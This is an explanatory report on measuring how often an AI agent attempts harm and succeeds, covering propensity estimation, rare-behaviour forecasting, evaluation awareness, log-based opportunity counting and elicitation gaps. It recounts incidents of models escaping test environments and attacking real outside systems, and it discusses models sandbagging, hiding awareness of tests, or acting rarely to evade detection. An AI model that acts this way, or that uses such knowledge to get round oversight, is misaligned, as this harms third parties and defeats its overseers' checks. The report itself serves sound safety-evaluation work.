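An average attempt rate depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose estimating the two separately. They treat a propensity as a position θ on a scale, such as the one from reckless to extremely cautious. Each task has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model does well if its position lies between them:

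P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how sharply performance falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. "Success" refers to getting the task right, not to causing harm. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average), and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so only a model between the two makes the best choice, which is the 50% chance of $30.

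The researchers tested preferences for red or blue, attitude to risk, extraversion, and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. A language model rated the limits of each task, and the researchers shifted six families of models in both directions on each scale. The estimated positions on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and including the models' capabilities improved the predictions.

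If this worked for harmful acts, the company could rate how tempting each real opportunity is and predict how often the model would attempt harm across the real mix of opportunities. This is quite uncertain, because the datasets were multiple-choice questions, made easy on purpose so that ability would not affect the answers. Preferring red over blue is very different from using a stolen key to finish a job.

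### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A bound of 0.1% is of limited use when a model has millions of opportunities, and lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test by measuring a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that any one answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always pass a single test, but testers can still measure that probability by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is one specific answer, they can instead compute the probability from those the model assigns to each word in it.

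Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast therefore estimates Q(n), the level that only one query in n reaches. This takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ and a is negative.
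4. Set S to 1/n for the planned number of queries, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight at high scores. They do not prove this, but they support it with the quality of the resulting forecasts and an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

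Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. On a straight line through these two points, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000, and 6.5% among a million.

The propensity in the risk calculation is the average elicitation probability across all opportunities, not the 6.5%, which describes only the worst query. Adding up the forecast probabilities for the million queries gives about 1.3 expected attempts, so the propensity is about 1.3 in a million.

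Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. From 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

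Another experiment was closer to propensity in the sense used here. Models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The researchers used test sets in which no prompt had made the model prefer the harmful answer to forecast how often one would. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method.

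The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so its forecasts don't account for users adapting their requests or putting the model to new uses. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail, and a different test set can give a noticeably different line. The largest deployments in the experiments were less than a thousand times the size of the test sets, so the accuracy of forecasts for billions of queries is unknown. Measuring elicitation probabilities for an agent would also require repeating long tasks many times.

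Reichherzer and colleagues offer a way to measure a very low failure rate on a given prompt with fewer runs. They compare a model before and after safety training, shift the safety-trained model back toward the earlier version until failures are common, and use the results to estimate its rate without the shift. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires access to both versions of the model, and it does not show the company which prompts real users will send.

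### Evaluation awareness

Even a realistic scenario gives a misleading rate if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They look for it by asking the model whether a conversation is a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activity.

Models are good at spotting conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Rates for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the study's measures of awareness.

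Making test environments more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising tests. Souly and colleagues built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant's working environment. When it ran ordinary tasks, the most accurate model they tested could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the tasks designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. This doesn't distort the estimate if equally suspicious tasks occur in real use, since the model would suspect a test there too. But for rare, high-stakes acts, such tasks mostly don't occur in real use.

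It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. Anthropic tried the reverse with Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. These experiments suggest that the effect varies considerably between behaviours, so a correction factor from one test should not be applied to another.

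The most common worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which makes the measured attempt rate too low. Suppose the coding agent recognises 90% of the company's 3,000 tests, never makes an attempt in those, and rarely suspects a test in real use. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the attempt rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the agent recognises every test, the results can't provide an upper bound.

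The company could discard the tests in which the agent mentions being tested. In the sabotage scenarios of Souly and colleagues, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Discarding 17.1% of 3,000 tests would raise the bound only to 0.12%. But the remaining tests may be the milder ones, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring their output will miss any awareness they act on without stating it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that internal signs of awareness increased with model size across 15 models.

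Tests can also overestimate how often a model would attempt the harm. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. Telling a model that it is in real use does not reliably remove the problem, since models given such a prompt still estimate a 15% to 55% chance that they are being evaluated.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This is reasonable when the results cannot support even an upper bound. For the coding agent, the company should at least report the 0.1% together with the share of tests the agent appeared to recognise.

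### Pervasive and context-dependent dispositions

The same average propensity can come from different dispositions. An agent with a pervasive disposition might have a small probability of misusing a credential at every opportunity, while one with a context-dependent disposition might misuse it half the time in one unusual situation and never anywhere else.

Suppose both agents have an average attempt rate of 0.05%, and the unusual situation makes up 1 in 1,000 opportunities. If the company tests 3,000 different tasks drawn at random from real use, it has a 22% chance of seeing no attempts, whichever agent it tests. If it instead draws 100 tasks and runs each 30 times, the chance is still 22% for the agent with the pervasive disposition but 90% for the one with the context-dependent disposition, because the 100 tasks probably won't include the unusual situation. When a disposition may depend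 on context, testing more distinct tasks is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

Anthropic draws a similar distinction, which it treats as a spectrum, between coherent misalignment, where one broadly consistent set of bad aims influences most of what a model does, and context-dependent misalignment, which only some inputs bring out. It considers coherent misalignment more dangerous because the model is more likely to act on its best opportunities and can combine small steps across many tasks. Coherent misalignment is also easier to find, since more inputs can reveal it. Anthropic therefore regards its alignment tests as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against the context-dependent kind, and relies more on monitored internal use to detect the latter.

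However, a pervasive aim may not produce frequent attempts. A model that wanted to avoid detection might act only when it was confident of success, or so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic tested whether its models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do so when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it, while Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings without those aids, all the models' action rates fell to zero. This is some evidence against those models avoiding detection by acting rarely, but a more capable model would need a new test.

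Because the attempt rate may depend on context, the coding agent's company can record attempts separately for different situations, such as failed tools, urgent requests and keys left in plain view. Each situation then has its own upper bound, which is much looser than the overall one. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests involved a failed tool, zero attempts among them would give an upper bound of 5%. Whether such a loose bound matters depends on how many of the agent's 2,000,000 tasks a year involve a failed tool and a credential within reach.

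## Counting the opportunities in real use

If the coding agent attempts the harm in 0.1% of opportunities, it would make 20 attempts a year if 20,000 of its 2,000,000 tasks were opportunities, and 2,000 if all of them were. The exposure rate, which is the share of tasks that are opportunities, therefore matters as much as the propensity. It is often easier to estimate because the company can look at what its agent has already done, but the company first has to decide which tasks count as opportunities.

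### What makes an occasion an opportunity

An agent can attempt a harmful act only if it has suitable tools and a target that those tools can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls such tools affordances, and examples include internet access, an email account and the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions the system is authorised to take through its affordances. To publish on a social media site, for example, a system needs both access to the site and permission to publish. Without that permission, it may still be able to read posts.

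Stix and colleagues also consider the deployment context, meaning the environment and the intended use. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that works in the army's targeting system. They propose managing risk through context, affordances and permissions because researchers still disagree about which capabilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control. These three also help with counting opportunities, since a company can usually check them without testing the model.

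A restriction removes an opportunity only if software enforces it. If the restriction is only a written rule, the agent can still take the action, and the rule makes that action unauthorised. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. The coding agent can likewise use credentials that a rule forbids, so the company should count what the agent can technically do.

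Some agents attempt a harm only in a particular situation, such as when the permitted route to completing the task has failed. The analyst can define opportunities narrowly, counting only cases where that situation arises, or broadly, averaging the propensity over cases with and without it. The agent described earlier makes an attempt only when the permitted route has failed, which happens in 2% of broadly defined opportunities, and it then does so 20% of the time. With 20,000 of these opportunities, the broad definition gives 20,000 × 0.4% = 80 attempts, and the narrow one gives 400 × 20% = 80. Multiplying the broad count by the narrow rate would wrongly give 4,000.

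An agent's failure rate also depends on how often it comes across the opportunity. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted cues for several hazards in agents' working environments and recorded whether the agents read them. Among the runs where the model read the cue for the hazard labelled "authority", Qwen3 235B failed in 56% and GPT-5.6 terra in 43%. Qwen3 looks safer across all runs, failing in 34% compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 terra, but it read the cue in only 55% of its runs, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 terra.

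Across all models, about 5% of the failures for this hazard happened in runs where the cue never reached the agent. A calculation that counted only runs where the agent read the cue would miss those failures. Similar cases for the coding agent would suggest that the fault tree lacks a pathway.

### Counting from logs

The company begins by listing the settings in which the agent runs, because its access differs between them. It counts the tasks in each setting from its logs, draws a random sample from each, and has engineers label every sampled task as an opportunity or not. Suppose they label 2,000 tasks per setting:

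| Setting | Tasks a year | Opportunities in 2,000 sampled tasks | Share | Estimated opportunities a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits and tests | 1,600,000 | 5 | 0.25% | 4,000 |
| Builds and releases | 300,000 | 60 | 3% | 9,000 |
| Repairs to live systems | 100,000 | 140 | 7% | 7,000 |
| All tasks | 2,000,000 | | 1% | 20,000 |

Repairs make up 5% of the tasks but 35% of the opportunities. The company has to scale up each setting separately, because pooling the samples would give 205 opportunities in 6,000 tasks, or 3.4%, and overstate the total at 68,000 a year. Scaling separately gives a 95% range of roughly 15,700 to 24,300 a year. Most of this uncertainty comes from code edits, where the engineers found only five opportunities, so any further labelling should start there.

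The engineers need to read the transcripts, because they can't learn much about what happened during a task from its outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents working under a safety policy, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. If a credential store would have given the agent a key but the agent never asked, the transcript won't show that opportunity, so the engineers also need to check what the store's permission settings were at the time of the task.

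Public collections of incidents cannot replace this count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records disclosed problems, so it cannot show how many opportunities passed without one. A single record may also cover one event, a whole campaign or a vulnerability. The registry does help analysts look for pathways, because it separates behaviour that only a test elicited from cases in which an agent acted.

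A new product has no logs to sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests running a small beta test in such cases. The company could label the beta tasks the same way, although early users may not resemble later ones.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Reading all 2,000,000 transcripts would take people too long, so the company might have a language model label them. Suppose the labeller flags 1.89% of tasks, or 37,800 a year. Engineers check it against tasks they have labelled themselves and find that it catches 90% of real opportunities and wrongly flags 1% of other tasks. The corrected share is

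(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%

This gives 20,000 opportunities again. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The labeller wrongly flags only one in a hundred ordinary tasks, but more than half of its flags are false because ordinary tasks far outnumber opportunities.

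The corrected count is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It would be about 31,000 at a true rate of 0.5% and about 8,800 at 1.5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 tasks known not to be opportunities. The company could instead have engineers review a random sample of the 37,800 flags, estimate how many of the total are real (here 18,000), and divide that estimate by the 90% detection rate.

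The detection rate is harder to check. The labeller misses 2,000 opportunities a year, scattered among 1.96 million unflagged tasks, so engineers who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts would expect to find about one.

### Growth in use, inside and outside the company

A deployment decision concerns the coming year, when use may differ from what the logs recorded. If use doubled over that year at a steady rate of growth, the agent would run about 2.9 million tasks and have 29,000 opportunities. The mix of work can matter as much as the volume. If repairs rose from 5% to 10% of tasks and replaced code edits, the number of opportunities would rise from 20,000 to 26,750 even if the total number of tasks stayed the same. New permissions can also create opportunities in tasks that previously had none. The coding agent's company expects the agent's use and permissions to stay the same, so it keeps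 the figure of 20,000.

A company that develops its own models should count internal and external use separately. Suppose customers run 100 million tasks a year, and 1 in 100,000 offers an opportunity for some serious harm. The developer's own staff run 1 million, and 1 in 100 does. Internal use then provides 10,000 opportunities and external use only 1,000. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes catastrophic harm from external use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, when the misalignment is already known or appears only in some contexts.

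The developer also has better records of internal use, but they may not cover everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's internal use of autonomous agents had grown beyond what traditional access controls and monitoring were built for. Its efforts to improve these controls had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A list of deployment settings should therefore include tests, since an agent under test can also reach real systems.

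### Matching the tests to real use

Once the company knows where its opportunities arise, it can correct an attempt rate measured on a different mix of tasks. Suppose it tested an earlier version of the agent on 3,000 staged opportunities, divided in proportion to the number of tasks in each setting:

| Setting | Tests | Attempts | Attempt rate | Share of real opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
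| Code edits and tests | 2,400 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Builds and releases | 450 | 9 | 2% | 45% |
| Repairs to live systems | 150 | 6 | 4% | 35% |

The raw attempt rate is 15 in 3,000, or 0.5%. To reweight it, the company multiplies each setting's rate by its share of real opportunities and adds the results:

0.20 × 0% + 0.45 × 2% + 0.35 × 4% = 2.3%

For 20,000 opportunities, the forecast rises from 100 attempts to 460. The original tests should have matched the mix of opportunities rather than the mix of tasks, because propensity is a rate per opportunity.

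Reweighting can make an estimate less precise. The 4% rate for repairs comes from six attempts in 150 tests, and its 95% range is about 1.5% to 8.5%. Reweighting also cannot account for a situation that the tests left out, since there is no rate to weight. Within each setting, the tests must still resemble the real opportunities.

The mix of tests also affects the upper bound that zero attempts can support. Suppose the current version had made no attempts in the same 3,000 tests. Zero attempts in 150 repair tests cannot rule out a 2% attempt rate for repairs. Repairs account for 35% of opportunities, so the upper bound on the overall propensity would be 0.7%. The 0.1% bound requires tests in the same proportions as real opportunities, which means 600 code edits, 1,350 builds and releases, and 1,050 repairs. The company divided its tests for the current version this way, so the 0.1% bound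 holds.

### The incidents of 2026 and their denominators

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In each incident, a Claude model that was supposed to find hidden data in a simulated network gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. One incident spanned four runs, all involving the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs in total. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one run in 23,500 if we count each run involved.

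The prompts in all these runs stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. An analyst who counted opportunities from the intended configuration would have found none.

The search had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. That brings the total to seven runs, and the denominator should include the missed transcripts as well as the 141,006. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests, training environments and subagent logs. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

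Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, although the models' behaviour had not changed. The first scan found signs of internet access in fewer than 2% of the transcripts, so most of the others are weak evidence about what a model would do with it. Finding all four known incidents again is also a limited check on the search, because a method that detected only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

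The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in its own tests that July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. One of those 10 was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

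These were unusual conditions. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and followed public instructions that one agent had left for reusing its accounts. If the 43 runs had been independent, the 95% range would be about 11% to 35%, but the real uncertainty is larger. The 21% may not apply even to the institute's later tests, since UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access.

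Anthropic obtained a still higher rate when it simulated one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. In their simulations of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

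| Result | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | 1 in 23,500 | runs that gained access to real outside systems | cyber tests where internet access was possible |
| Anthropic, wider search | 1 in 69 million | the same, with one more run | transcripts of many kinds, mostly without signs of internet access |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 21% | runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, whether or not it worked | runs of one hacking challenge, with internet access and without cyber filters |
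| Anthropic, simulation, Mythos 5 | about 80% | runs with a severely harmful action | simulated runs modelled on one incident |

Anthropic's two searches counted only cases where the model gained access, so their rates combine propensity with success. The UK AISI rate includes failed attempts, so it is closer to a propensity, but for a model told to hack something. Anthropic points out that cyber tests encourage persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. UK AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

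The 21% and 1 in 69 million rates give no basis for forecasting the coding agent's behavior, because it is a different model doing different work. Applying the 21% to its 20,000 opportunities would forecast about 4,200 attempts a year, and applying 1 in 69 million to its 2,000,000 tasks would forecast 0.03 successful attempts. The company can make better use of the incidents by searching its logs for the conditions that preceded them, such as tasks with no permitted solution and systems that the agent can reach although its instructions state otherwise. It can then count how often each condition occurs and stage tests for it.

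## Estimating whether an attempt would succeed, and how much testing misses

The coding agent's company now has a count of opportunities and an upper bound on how often the agent would use a credential it finds. It still needs the success probability, meaning the chance that the live system carries out the change and nobody reverses it within a day. Testers estimate this by telling the agent to make the attempt and counting how often it succeeds. Their estimate can be too low if they don't get the agent to perform at its best, or too high if their copy of the system is easier to attack than the live one.

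### Running success trials

The company builds a copy of its live systems with the same access rules, alerts and on-call engineers, but no real customers. In each trial, the company gives the agent a credential it is not allowed to use and instructs it to change a system in the copy and keep the change in place. The trial succeeds if the change is still there after 24 hours. Ten of 200 trials succeed, so the estimated success rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 2.4% to 9%.

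The safeguards in the copy have to work as they do in reality. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that UK AISI moved beyond "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, because they are too simple and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute instead built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools.

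People's behaviour is harder to reproduce in a test than software. Engineers who know that a trial is under way will read their alerts more closely than usual, and after 50 trials they will recognise the next one. The company can spread the trials over several months and teams without announcing when they happen.

A refusal doesn't count as a failed attempt, because the propensity estimate already accounts for the agent's reluctance and would otherwise be double-counting it. If the agent had refused in 50 of the 200 trials and succeeded in 10, the success rate would be 10 in 150, or 6.7%. Evaluators often avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Filters and monitors outside the model should stay on, unless they would be missing in the threat being studied, such as theft of the model.

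The wording of the instruction also affects the success rate. An agent that uses a stolen key only to finish a bug fix has no reason to hide the change, and may mention it in its summary. In its trials, the company tells the agent to keep the change in place, so the results probably overstate the success rate of an agent that finds a key by chance. The trials better represent an agent that deliberately seeks access.

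### Whole trials and multiplied steps

When a harm takes many steps, the company may not be able to run enough trials to see one complete success. Evaluators then often test the steps separately and multiply the success rates, which can give exactly the right answer. The live system carried out the change in 40 of the company's 200 trials, and 10 of those 40 changes lasted a day, so 20% × 25% again gives 5%.

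The 25% has to be measured on changes that the agent itself made. If the company had instead tested ordinary faulty changes, and only 10% of them had lasted a day, the product would have been 2%, which is too low.

Testing steps separately can also produce very strong claims from few runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 result from Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task into four milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared starting point for each. For two Gemini models, all 40 runs failed. Phuong and colleagues gave each milestone an independent uniform prior and calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. If the same agent had failed 40 runs of the whole task, a uniform prior would give an upper bound of 8.6%, or about 1 in 12.

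The first bound is more than 200 times lower because it multiplies four small probabilities as if they were independent. But the agent might have failed at every milestone for the same reason, such as misusing one tool. Correcting that mistake could raise all four probabilities at once, and the chance of completing the task would rise far more than the bound implies.

A prepared starting point may also differ from the situation an agent would reach by itself. An agent that has worked through the early steps may have notes or access that the testers did not think to provide, or it may find a route that skips a milestone. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can understate success on the whole task. The company can reduce this problem by saving the situations its agent reaches in whole trials and starting tests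 of later steps from them.

### Retries

A test that allows one try understates the risk if a real task leaves time for ten. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Ten tries help much less if they fail for a shared reason. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an agent's average pass rate from the way its success probability varies between tasks, which the average does not reveal. Suppose a quarter of the company's live systems have weak monitoring. Each try against those has a 20% chance of success, and no try against the others ever works. The average is still 5% per try, but after ten tries it rises only to 22%. Failed tries can also alert the defenders. The table compares these cases:

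| Situation | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Tries are independent | 5% | 40% |
| A quarter of systems are weak (20% per try), the rest never give way | 5% | 22% |
| Each failed try has a 30% chance of ending the attack | 5% | 15% |
| One system in 20 always gives way, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

One trial against each of 200 systems cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated trials against the same systems can, because successes will cluster on a few of them if the systems differ.

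In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of retries for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release publicly. They counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of k tries worked. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably deter anyone trying to avoid detection.

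The coding agent's company lets the agent retry within a trial as often as it could within a real task. The company's 5% figure is therefore the chance of success per task, including retries. Raising it to 40% to account for retries would count them twice. The exposure rate already counts attempts in other tasks as separate opportunities.

### The elicitation gap

The trials measure what the testers got the agent to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and what the model can or would do under other conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. It also cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation method affected performance on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version.

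An early survey of the problem is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training, typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One example of each of their five kinds is:

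| Kind | Example | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times the compute per answer |
| Tools | teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and others | over 20 on some benchmarks | fine-tuning, 0.1% of training |
| Scaffolding | software that has the model explore and review several solutions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times the compute per answer |
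| Choosing among solutions | a second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | fine-tuning, 0.05% of training, and 200 times the compute per answer |
| Better data | fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | over 22 on a coding benchmark | fine-tuning, 0.04% of training |

These figures are rough and come from models that are now several generations old. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the papers they used may have picked benchmarks that favored each technique. A large multiple can also simply mean that extra training does little for that task. Nor can the multiples be used to scale a success rate, since a gain worth 20 times the training compute might raise the rate from 5% to 6% or to 60%. Still, the survey shows that a user with little money can get much better performance from a model than a basic test measures.

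In 2024 METR published a protocol for deciding how much effort to put into elicitation. Testers correct the failures that are easy to correct and count the rest as genuine. A failure is easy to correct if, for example, the test software cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent gave up with most of its time left. If the agent misunderstands how a technical system works, that failure is harder to correct and more likely to reflect a real limit. METR hoped a small experienced team could complete the process within a month, but warned that correcting failures during the test could take a lot of labour.

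The coding agent's company follows a similar process. Its testers read the transcripts of the 190 failed trials and find that the agent often waited for commands that had already timed out, or stopped after its first plan failed. They repair the tool, explain its limits in the prompt and allow more time. They then run 200 new trials, because changes developed on the old trials could seem more effective there than they really are. The agent now succeeds in 40 trials, or 20%, with a 95% range of about 15% to 26%. The safeguards are unchanged, so the increase from 5% to 20% is due to elicitation. This increase raises the estimated risk fourfold, whatever the other factors are.

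The new range does not overlap the old one of 2.4% to 9%. A statistical range reflects only random sampling variation in one kind of test, so it can't show whether a better test would produce a different result.

### Fine-tuning and deliberate underperformance

The company could go further and train the agent to succeed. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss to estimate the worst that someone could do after downloading it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and who could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on 264 hacking challenges with a command line.

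Retraining changed the results much more in biology than in hacking. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. In hacking, the original model already attempted every challenge, and training improved its results so little that chance could explain the difference. Supervised training on another model's solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps each added no more than four percentage points. On five simulated networks, none of the models tested ever succeeded without hints. Most failures happened because the model mismanaged its time, mishandled its tools or dropped promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking skill.

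The size of the gap in one field is therefore a poor guide to the gap in another. It was large where the test had mostly measured refusals and small where the model was already attempting the tasks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have missed some of the model's ability, because their training data were limited and their agent software was basic.

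Training may also fail to reveal an ability that a model is hiding. A model might recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, to avoid restrictions or retraining. Developers can counter this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding and so makes successful behaviour more common. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that if a dangerous capability does not appear even after such training, the developer has a stronger case that the model is safe. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so it has little to reward if the model avoids its best strategies during training. The paper studies this in a simulation of the biology training that Wallace and colleagues used.

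Deliberate underperformance would matter most if the coding agent had aims of its own. An agent that uses a key because that is the quickest way to finish a job has little reason to fail on purpose when testers ask it to succeed.

### The same gap in propensity

An attempt rate measured in tests can also be too low because real use prompts attempts that the tests did not. Better tools can raise the attempt rate without changing the agent's inclinations. For example, an agent with a better search tool may find and use the key in a log file that it would have missed with a poor one. A longer time limit also gives an agent more chances to run out of permitted options. The changes that raised the coding agent's success rate from 5% to 20% might therefore raise its attempt rate too.

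The two gaps call for different corrections. To estimate success, the company wants to measure the agent's best performance, because the agent may perform that well in real use. To estimate propensity, it wants the average rate over real opportunities, so it should test with the tools, time limits and working memory the agent will have in use, and repeat the tests when any of these change. OpenAI moved toward this for GPT-6 Astra with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

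If the company's 3,000 propensity tests used the old tool and time limit, the 0.1% bound applies to the agent with those settings. Combining it with the 20% success rate assumes that the better settings leave the attempt rate unchanged. The company can check this by rerunning some of the propensity tests with the new settings.

### A network that one model never broke and two later ones always did

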